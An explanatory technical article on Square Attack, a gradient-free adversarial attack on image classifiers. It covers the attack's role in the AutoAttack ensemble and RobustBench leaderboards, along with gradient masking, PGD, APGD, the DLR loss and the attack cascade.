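# Square Attack in AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboards

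## Robust accuracy and misleading gradients

Square Attack searches for small changes to an image that make an image classifier mislabel it. It uses only the classifier's output scores, trying random changes and keeping those that help. Since 2020 it has been one of four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test of how well classifiers resist such changes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their AutoAttack results. AutoAttack's other three attacks use gradients, computed from the model's internals, to decide in which direction to change each pixel. This normally works much better than trial and error, but some models have useless gradients and are still easy to fool, so a test that relied on gradients alone would rate them as safe.

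### What robust accuracy measures

A classifier gives each possible class a score, or logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that the prediction comes out wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the threat model supplies it: the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example x′ for an image x of class c by three conditions:

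$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq c, \qquad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

Here g_k is the score for class k. The model must misclassify x′, x′ must lie within distance ε of the original, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1 so that x′ is still an image.

The letter p indicates how distance is measured. Under the L∞ ("L-infinity") norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value move up to eight steps either way. A red value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker can change all the values at once, and an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels with three values each). The L2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With the usual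 L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could move one value by about 127 steps, or all 3,072 by a little over two steps each.

Real attackers have no reason to stay within either limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that these threat models are "highly limited", but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. The norms also make the question precise enough to answer.

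Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every allowed change. There are too many changes to test one by one. Even if each value could take only the 17 whole-number settings within eight steps of its original, the number of possible versions of one CIFAR-10 image would have about 3,780 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. No known method therefore does it efficiently as networks grow.

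Evaluators estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the correctly classified images for which it finds no adversarial example. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a weak attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, and those images are then wrongly counted as robust. The result is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy, to set against the upper bound from attacks. Croce and Hein tested one network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points, and the 96.38% reported in the paper that proposed the network was too high. Few models have bounds this close. Proofs often give figures far below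 the true robust accuracy, especially for networks that weren't trained with the proof in mind, and most models have only an upper bound.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its step for the L∞ norm as

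$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

L is the loss, which grows as the model, with parameters θ, does worse on the correct class y. Its gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction (+1, −1 or 0), and the attack moves each value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set S around the original image. The attack repeats these steps many times, often starting from a random point.

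PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, and it is of little help if the computed gradients are wrong.

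### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) coined the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. For example, a defender might replace a neural network with a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image. The paper explained that these defenses fail because changes to the input can still fool the model, and an attacker can find such changes by training a substitute model, creating adversarial examples against it, and using them on the defended model.

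Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the masking they found in published defenses by cause, and worked out a remedy for each. (They wrote "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of the defense. The two terms have since become nearly interchangeable.)

*Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect. Often the culprit is a preprocessing step g that cleans the image before the classifier f receives it, for instance by rounding pixel values. A rounding function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero and nothing useful passes back through it. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA): run the true g when computing the output, but put a smooth substitute in its place when computing the gradient. Since a cleaned image looks much like the original, the substitute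 can be as crude as doing nothing at all:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

The gradient is then slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps, but it works. The simpler approach of using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes worked far worse or not at all.

*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that randomly transform the image or the network on every run. A single gradient reflects only one random draw, so an attack step based on it may fail on the next draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws to estimate the gradient of the model's average behavior.

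*Vanishing or exploding gradients* typically arise when a defense repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input. This loop is equivalent to one extremely deep network, and the gradient through it shrinks toward zero or grows extremely large. Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

They applied these tools to nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker who knows the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The stronger of the other two was the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated by PGD. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

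### How a confident model produces a zero gradient

Nobody has to design masking for it to appear. The most common loss, cross-entropy, can produce it through rounding alone. It turns the scores z into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

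If the model is nearly certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient has a weight close to zero. In exact arithmetic, this would not affect PGD under the L∞ norm, which uses only the signs of the gradient, not its size. But computers usually run these models in single precision, which has no positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵.

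Suppose a model with two classes gives them scores of 110 and 0. The wrong class has probability e⁻¹¹⁰, roughly 10⁻⁴⁸, which the computer rounds to 0, and it rounds the other probability to 1. Both weights are then exactly zero, so the gradient is zero at every pixel and PGD never leaves its starting point. If both scores are divided by 10, the wrong class has probability e⁻¹¹, about 0.00002, which the computer doesn't round to 0, so the gradient is no longer zero. The division changes no prediction, because the highest score is still the highest. The two versions of the model therefore have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy, but the version with the larger scores looks invulnerable to PGD.

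Croce and Hein ran this experiment on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), using 1,000 test images, 100 steps of PGD and ε = 0.031. With the original scores, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. On the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. AutoAttack's version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%, which made the model look almost immune, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they presumably had not relied on a plain cross-entropy attack.

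Misleading gradients made an early defense, defensive distillation, look more robust than it was. Defensive distillation trains a network with its scores divided by a "temperature" T and then removes the division, which leaves the scores about T times too large. With T = 100, the standard attack at the time succeeded on 0.45% of MNIST images. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) restored the division by T, made two other minor changes, and succeeded on 96.4%.

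Rounding can also do damage without making a gradient exactly zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyze nonzero gradients with a large relative error. They again propose rescaling, this time by the gap between the two highest scores at each step. In their tests, this beat the usual losses, including DLR, the scale-independent loss that AutoAttack uses alongside cross-entropy.

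### Checking the attack

High robust accuracy can result from a robust model or an ineffective attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of an ineffective attack, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist for anyone proposing a defense.

A black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, should not beat a white-box attack, which can use everything inside the model. The white-box attacker also has the outputs and could ignore everything else, so if the black-box attack wins, the extra information must be misleading the white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks on individual images as well as on average, and expect very few images on which the gradient-based attack fails and the gradient-free one succeeds. The Atzmon model is a clear case of the black-box attack winning, since Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 47.99%,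 more than 30 points lower than the cross-entropy attack did.

Another rule is that any attack should succeed if the budget ε is large enough. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray, and no classifier can do better than guess. At 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy should be 0%, and a higher figure means the attack is failing.

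Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, when they attacked classifiers they had trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. On one small convolutional network, an iterative attack called MIM, essentially PGD with momentum, still left 16.6% accuracy at ε = 255/255. AutoAttack's version of PGD left 16.8% at 4/255 and 64.4% at 255/255, so the attack did worse when allowed larger changes. The network had no defense, and the cause was the one described above. For one image, the two scores were 49.2 and −48.6, and the software computed probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. When the researchers switched to a loss based on the plain difference between the scores, the network's accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255.

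A second copy of the network, trained without ambiguous marks, kept 100% accuracy at 255/255 under every iterative attack on the cross-entropy loss, but fell to 0% under a cruder attack that takes a single gradient step. Both results showed that the iterative attacks were broken. Yet under the repaired attack, the network still had 92.1% accuracy at 32/255 and only fell to 0% at 255/255. Failing the check therefore proved that the first measurement was worthless, but not that the model was weak at small budgets.

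Passing the checks proves even less. Carlini and colleagues call their own list neither necessary nor sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a conclusive test, though the signs do not cover every case of masking. Gradient-free attacks also have limits. In 2019, the best of them did poorly against models that randomize their outputs.

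AutoAttack makes the black-box comparison a routine part of testing by running Square Attack alongside three gradient-based attacks, without tuning their settings to the model. RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models at fixed perturbation budgets and ranks them by the resulting robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the budgets are 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm.

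## How Square Attack works without gradients

Square Attack is a form of random search, a method that dates from the 1960s. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, adapted the method to images by working out which random changes are worth trying. The attack keeps a change only if it lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

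$$m(x') = z_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x')$$

The model classifies the image correctly while the margin is positive, and the attack has found an adversarial example once the margin is negative. Each evaluation of the model on one image counts as a query, and the attack stops if it has not succeeded within a preset number of queries.

### The search under the L∞ norm

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it randomly shifts all the red values by either +ε or −ε, then does the same separately for green and blue. It uses the whole budget on every pixel from the start because successful L∞ adversarial examples usually have nearly every value at one limit or the other. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they had found that convolutional networks, the standard type for images, were particularly sensitive to them.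 On one undefended convolutional network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the median successful attack at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) took one query, so the stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successful attacks.

If the stripes don't fool the model, the attack repeats the following steps:

1. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule.
2. Pick a random position for a square of h × h pixels.
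3. For each color channel, pick plus or minus at random, and set every value in the square to its original value plus ε or minus ε. (A value that would fall outside the range from 0 to 1 stops at the edge of it.)
4. Query the model on the new image and compute the margin.
5. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the lowest so far. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.

Suppose ε = 8/255 and a pixel's red value is originally 100 out of 255. The stripes change it to 92 or 108. If a later square covers the pixel and has a positive sign for red, the value becomes 108 either way. The code adds 2ε, which is 16 on this scale, and then limits the result to 108, so 92 becomes 108, while 108 becomes 124 and is reduced to 108. Squares can overlap, so a later square can overwrite an earlier one that is no longer useful.

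The squares shrink as the search goes on. For CIFAR-10 models, Andriushchenko and colleagues started with squares covering 30% of the image, or about 18 × 18 of its 32 × 32 pixels. In a 10,000-query run, the schedule halves the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and by the end the attack is changing one pixel at a time. The initial area is the only setting an evaluator has to choose, apart from the number of queries and restarts.

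Here is how two updates might go on a photograph of a cat, with invented scores for three of the ten classes:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Frog | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stripes | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | Starting point |
| With first square | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | Kept |
| With second square as well | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.8 | Discarded |

The first square brings the cat and dog scores closer together, so the attack keeps it. The second lowers the cat score further, but it lowers the dog score even more. Frog is now the closest competitor, 0.8 behind cat. This gap is larger than the 0.6 gap after the first square, so the attack discards the second square and tries another on the image with the first square. The discarded square used one query and had no other effect.

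Progress is usually slow on difficult images. Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted the margin for some of the ImageNet photographs that needed the most queries, and it fell gradually, with few large drops from any single square.

Square Attack changes square regions because a square covers more complete filter windows than other shapes of the same area. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image, each of which responds to a small window of, say, 3 × 3 pixels. A change can affect a filter most strongly if it covers the whole window. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows of this size, while a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14 and a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10. If the attack scattered the same 36 pixels around the image, they would rarely fill even one window.

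The researchers tested these choices on an undefended ImageNet network, again at ε = 0.05. Square Attack needed 73 queries on average. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square took 339, and using squares but choosing the sign separately for every pixel took 153. Starting from random noise instead of stripes took 91. Every variant eventually fooled the network on all the images it had classified correctly, so on an easy target the design only reduces the number of queries. With a fixed number of queries against a robust model, a slower search could miss adversarial examples.

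In the L2 version, changes to all pixels share one budget, so the attack removes the change in one random window and uses the freed budget to make a stronger change in another.

### Why misleading gradients don't stop the search

Square Attack compares the scores of two images, which can differ by 2ε at every pixel in the square. It never computes a gradient, which would describe how the scores respond to an infinitesimally small change. The version in Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, switches off gradient computation for the entire search.

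A defense might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 100 and 100.1 both become 96, so the gradient is zero. Square Attack sets the value to either 92 or 108. A value of 92 still rounds to 96, but 108 rounds to 112, so the classifier receives a different image and its scores can change. If the margin falls, the attack keeps the square, even though the function is flat on both sides of the step.

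Square Attack can also make progress on the overconfident model with scores of 110 and 0. The model's cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero in single precision, but a square that lowers the first score to 109.5 also lowers the margin to 109.5, so the attack keeps that square. Dividing all the scores by 10 would divide every margin by 10 but wouldn't change which of two margins is lower. With the same random draws, the search would therefore make the same decisions on both versions of the model, apart from rare ties caused by rounding.

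Correct gradients can also be unhelpful. If the loss has many small peaks, PGD climbs the nearest one and stays there, even if an adversarial example lies just beyond it. A square that shifts hundreds of values at once can jump over the dip in between. Square Attack can also get stuck, at an image where no single square of the current size lowers the margin, but not in all the same places as PGD.

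The search still needs scores that change informatively when the input changes. The attack discards any square that leaves the margin unchanged, so a model that returned only its chosen label would give the search no guidance until it happened to hit an adversarial example. The overconfident model would cause the same problem if it returned probabilities instead of raw scores, because the computer would round them to 1 and 0, making the margin 1 for almost every image the attack tried. Randomness in a model can also mislead the search, because a margin may be low by luck and later squares then have to beat it. For randomized models, Croce and Hein therefore averaged the margin over 20 evaluations before accepting a square. Even a deterministic model's scores can steadily lead the search away from adversarial examples.

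### Tests on models that resisted gradient attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on several models on which PGD had given misleading results. One was Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3 to pixel values between 0 and 1. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) had already reported that the network was highly vulnerable to L2 changes and did little better than a model that turns every pixel black or white. But PGD was bad at finding the L2 changes that fooled the network.

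*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) showed that when networks learn to resist L∞ changes on MNIST, they tend to mask their gradients against attacks in other norms. Most pixels in the digits are close to pure black or pure white, so a network can undo any change of up to 0.3 by treating everything below 0.5 as black and everything above it as white. The L2 norm allows larger changes to fewer pixels. With an L2 budget of 2.5, an attacker can move 24 of the 784 pixels by 0.51 each, which is enough to make the network treat 24 black pixels as white. But the thresholding function is flat on either side of 0.5, so the gradient gives little indication of which 24 to choose.

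At this budget, the network kept 69.2% accuracy under one run of PGD, 51.3% under 10 runs and 36.0% under 100. One run of Square Attack, with 10,000 queries, reduced accuracy to 2.4%, so an evaluator who had only run PGD 100 times would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 33 points. The difference isn't due to a lucky random seed. At the smaller budget of 2.0, Square Attack left 16.0% accuracy on average over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, while 100 runs of PGD left 59.8%.

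Avoiding the model's gradients wasn't enough by itself. SignHunter, another score-based black-box attack, left robust accuracy at 94.9% with an L2 budget of 2.5, a weaker result than a single run of PGD. Its L2 version changes every pixel by the same amount. Spreading the budget evenly over 784 pixels allows a change of only about 0.09 per pixel, and training had made the network robust to changes three times as large.

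Adversarial training on strong gradient-based attacks can also produce a model that looks more robust under those attacks than it is, even though adversarial training held up best in the tests by Athalye and colleagues. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on gradient-based attacks in three norms at once (L∞, L2 and L1, which limits the sum of the changes). The network learned to resist L∞ changes but only appeared to resist the other two, and its accuracy fell to 52% under gradient-free attacks.

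Two further tests involved defenses from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar scores to pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalizes large scores. Both take much less computation than adversarial training because they don't need adversarial examples during training. Kannan and colleagues reported that clean logit pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

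Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing mostly filled the loss with local peaks. The original models weren't public, so they trained their own and attacked them on 1,000 test images. On MNIST, PGD with its usual settings left accuracy at 62.4% for clean logit pairing and 70.6% for logit squeezing. More and larger steps lowered these to 29.1% and 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts lowered them to 4.1% and 5.0%. For some images, PGD found an adversarial example only from an unusually good starting point.

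Andriushchenko and colleagues then ran Square Attack once on the same models, with 20,000 queries. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left:

| Model | PGD, usual settings | PGD, tuned, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
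| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

PGD had 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. At 200 steps per restart, the MNIST attack could take 2 million gradient computations for one image, compared with 20,000 evaluations without gradients for Square Attack. Square Attack's single run came within about 2 points of PGD or beat it on three of the four models, but PGD was clearly better on the CIFAR-10 network with logit squeezing.

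Mosbach and colleagues had also tried SPSA, which estimates a gradient using only the model's outputs. One run left the two MNIST models with 44.8% and 54.1% accuracy. Estimating the gradient of a bumpy loss doesn't remove the bumps, so SPSA had much the same trouble as PGD.

Square Attack also broke a randomized defense called post-averaging, which averages a network's outputs over random points around the image. At ε = 8/255, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, where PGD had left 88.4% and 76.1%.

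PGD had given misleading results on all of these models. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested Square Attack under the L∞ norm on two MNIST networks that really were robust, and that other researchers had been attacking for some time with no limit on computation. One came from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The strongest previous attack on it, which used gradients, had lowered its robust accuracy to 93.33% at ε = 0.3. Square Attack lowered it to 92.58%, using 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each.

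The other was the network of Mądry and colleagues again, this time in the norm they had trained it for. In *MNIST challenge* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues invited researchers to attack it and ran the submitted images through the network themselves. One run of PGD with 100 steps reduced its accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%. Square Attack, which Croce submitted in January 2020, reduced it to 88.25% without using gradients. The best attack on the leaderboard, from 2021, reduced it to 88.00%.

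These budgets are larger than the single run of 5,000 queries that Croce and Hein later set for AutoAttack. The L2 test used twice as many queries, the logit tests four times as many, and the TRADES test up to 200 times as many. The smaller budget made little difference, at least on the two robust MNIST networks. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.97% on TRADES, still below the earlier record of 93.33%, and to 88.56% on the network of Mądry and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the L2 and logit results would hold equally well with only 5,000 queries.

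Croce and Hein, who put the attack into a standard test, also co-wrote *Square Attack* with two others. This overlap casts little doubt on the attack's successes, since anyone can check an adversarial example by running the model on it. It matters more for the choice of models and for how hard the researchers tried to make the competing attacks work. The logit pairing and squeezing models, for example, came from a paper that Andriushchenko and Hein had co-written.

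Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) later independently measured what Square Attack contributes to AutoAttack. In *Less is More?*, they ran the four attacks in sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against a model whose defense relies on masked gradients, the three gradient-based attacks succeeded on about 76% of the images, and adding Square Attack raised this to about 86%. Against three adversarially trained models, Square Attack added at most 0.1 percentage points and roughly doubled the number of model evaluations.

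## How AutoAttack combines its four attacks

AutoAttack always runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack in that order, with the same settings. An evaluator supplies only the model, the norm and the budget ε. Croce and Hein fixed everything else because they blamed many inflated results on badly tuned attacks, even in papers that had tried to follow the checklist of Carlini and colleagues. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

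### APGD and its step size

Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and the best size depends on the model. Croce and Hein tried several sizes on dozens of models, using the cross-entropy loss. On a CIFAR-10 model by Shafahi and colleagues (2019), steps of ε/10 reduced accuracy to 44.45%, and steps of 2ε reduced it to 48.83%. On another by Zhang and Xu (2020), the larger steps worked better, reducing accuracy to 62.52%, compared with 71.69% for the smaller ones. An evaluator who used the same step size for both models would have overstated the robust accuracy of at least one.

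APGD, short for Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and halves the step size when progress stalls. If ε = 8/255, the first steps are 16/255, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update also includes some of the previous one, which keeps the early, large steps from changing direction too abruptly:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} s^{(k)}\right)$$

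$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

Here η is the step size, s is the step direction (under the L∞ norm, the sign of the gradient), and Π again moves the result to the nearest allowed point.

In a run of 100 steps, APGD has checkpoints after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. At each one, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

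- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, 16 successful steps out of 22 are too few, so the step size falls from 2ε to ε. After every halving, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The long stretch before the first checkpoint lets it explore the allowed set, and the shorter stretches afterward let it refine the best image it has found.

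Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at seven fixed step sizes on four adversarially trained models, and APGD left lower robust accuracy for any given number of steps. On the Zhang and Xu model, however, APGD left robust accuracy at 69.36%, almost 7 points higher than PGD with steps of 2ε did. Croce and Hein suspect that defenses like this one distort the loss so much that following it closely stops helping, and that PGD with very large steps works as a kind of informed random search.

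### The DLR loss

APGD-CE maximizes the cross-entropy loss, so it fails when large scores make the gradient round to zero. One alternative is to maximize the negative of the margin. This avoids the rounding of probabilities, but the loss still grows or shrinks with the scores, so an extreme scale could cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between scores, and called the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

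$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{m(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here m is the margin and z with a number in brackets is the score at that rank, so the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If a photograph of a cat has scores of 5.2 for cat, 4.0 for dog and 3.1 for frog, and all other scores are lower, the loss is −1.2/2.1, or about −0.57. Inflating all the scores together doesn't change the loss. Adding 100 to every score leaves both differences the same, and multiplying every score by 10 gives −12/21, which is still about −0.57.

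The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the image correctly and positive when it doesn't. For a correctly classified image with a given gap between the top two scores, the loss is higher when the third score is much lower. For example, top scores of 5, 4 and 1 give −0.25, while 5, 4 and 3.9 give −0.91. Maximizing the loss therefore tends to raise the score of one competing class at a time.

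On a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang (2019), APGD reduced accuracy on 1,000 images to 70.8% with the cross-entropy loss and to 41.0% with the DLR loss. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, however, cross-entropy reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points more than DLR, which is a reason to keep both losses.

APGD-T aims at one wrong class t at a time, with a slightly different loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

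The original denominator would fail for some targets. In the cat example, if the attack aimed at frog, the third-highest class, the numerator and the denominator would both be 5.2 − 3.1. The loss would stay at −1, with zero gradient, as long as the ranking stayed the same. Including the fourth-highest score prevents this, but the loss then needs at least four classes.

APGD-T runs 100 steps toward each of nine target classes. On CIFAR-10, each image has only nine wrong classes, so the attack targets all of them. ImageNet models usually have 999 wrong classes, and the attack targets only the nine that score highest on the original image. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if the predicted class is not the target.

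### FAB-T

The two versions of PGD search for the highest loss within the budget. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and AutoAttack counts that change as a success if it is no larger than ε.

At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and another class as if it were flat, and moves toward the nearest point on it while staying close to the original image. Under the L∞ norm, the distance from the current image to such a flat boundary is

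$$d_t = \frac{|z_y - z_t|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_t) \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Making all the scores ten times larger multiplies the top and bottom by 10 and leaves the distance unchanged. FAB also uses the gradients of the scores themselves, without converting them to probabilities. This helps explain why it reduced accuracy to 40.79% on the overconfident model of Atzmon and colleagues, where APGD-CE barely worked. It still needs gradients that point somewhere useful, so a model that rounds its inputs would defeat it.

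FAB-T is the targeted version. It considers only the boundary with one target class at a time, and goes through nine targets, like APGD-T.

### Why the attacks differ

One reason Croce and Hein give for combining different kinds of attack is that any single attack may fail badly on some models. On each model, they compared every attack in their original ensemble with the best single attack. The largest gap was 85 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and just under 11 for APGD with the DLR loss. At least one of the four worked well on every model they tested.

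The other reason is that attacks of equal strength can succeed on different images. On a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues (2019), APGD with the DLR loss left 60.64% accuracy and FAB left 60.62%. Accuracy fell to 59.65% when an image counted as broken if any of the four attacks fooled the model on it. The test set has 10,000 images, so the other attacks fooled the model on 97 images that FAB did not.

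### Ten images in the cascade

AutoAttack doesn't run every attack on every image. Each attack receives only the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Here is how this might go with ten invented images, labeled A to J:

| Stage | Images tested | Newly misclassified | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
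| No attack | A–J | J | 90% |
| APGD-CE | A–I | A, B, C | 60% |
| APGD-T | D–I | D, E | 40% |
| FAB-T | F–I | F | 30% |
| Square Attack | G, H, I | G | 20% |

H and I survive, so the measured robust accuracy is 20%. The model already misclassified J, so no attack needed to run on it.

Suppose Square Attack could also have fooled the model on A, B and D. It never received those images, so it gets credit only for G. The drop in accuracy at the last stage measures how many images Square Attack fooled the model on after the gradient-based attacks had failed, and is a poor measure of how strong Square Attack is by itself. Running the four attacks in a different order would change how much credit each one gets, but not the final accuracy, apart from random variation. To measure the strength of each attack, evaluators can use a separate mode that runs all four on the full test set.

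The order also saves computation. If Square Attack came first, it would have to attack nine images instead of three. The *eval log* of one AutoAttack run, which a user uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the saving from skipping images that the model already misclassifies. The model had 93.27% accuracy before any attack, so APGD-CE had to process only 9,327 of the 10,000 test images. These fit into 37 batches of up to 256, while all 10,000 would have needed 40.

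### Square Attack's settings and cost

In AutoAttack, Square Attack gets one run of at most 5,000 queries per image. The first squares cover 80% of the image (p = 0.8), compared with the 30% that Andriushchenko and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The squares then shrink on the schedule for a 10,000-query run. Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend rescaling the schedule for other query limits, which would make the squares shrink twice as fast in a 5,000-query run, but Croce and Hein did not rescale it. A copy of the AutoAttack code on Hugging Face uses the same settings, including no rescaling.

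For an image of 32 × 32 pixels, the side length is the square root of p × 1,024, rounded to a whole number. At the start this is √819.2, or about 29 pixels. Each time the schedule halves p, the side shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. The published schedule has eight halvings. The code in Torchattacks, which refers to the AutoAttack repository, has an additional one after 500 queries, so the table gives both:

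| Queries | Side in pixels, published schedule | Side in pixels, Torchattacks code |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 29 | 29 |
| 11–50 | 20 | 20 |
| 51–200 | 14 | 14 |
| 201–500 | 10 | 10 |
| 501–1,000 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 7 | 5 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 5 | 4 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Above 8,000 | 2 | 1 |

AutoAttack's version of Square Attack stops at 5,000 queries, so it never reaches the last two stages of the schedule, which make the finest adjustments. On the published schedule, the squares shrink from 29 pixels a side to 4, and the attack misses the 3-pixel and 2-pixel stages. With the extra halving, the squares get down to 3 pixels. Torchattacks rescales the schedule by default, so its Square Attack reaches small squares sooner than AutoAttack's unless the evaluator changes that setting.

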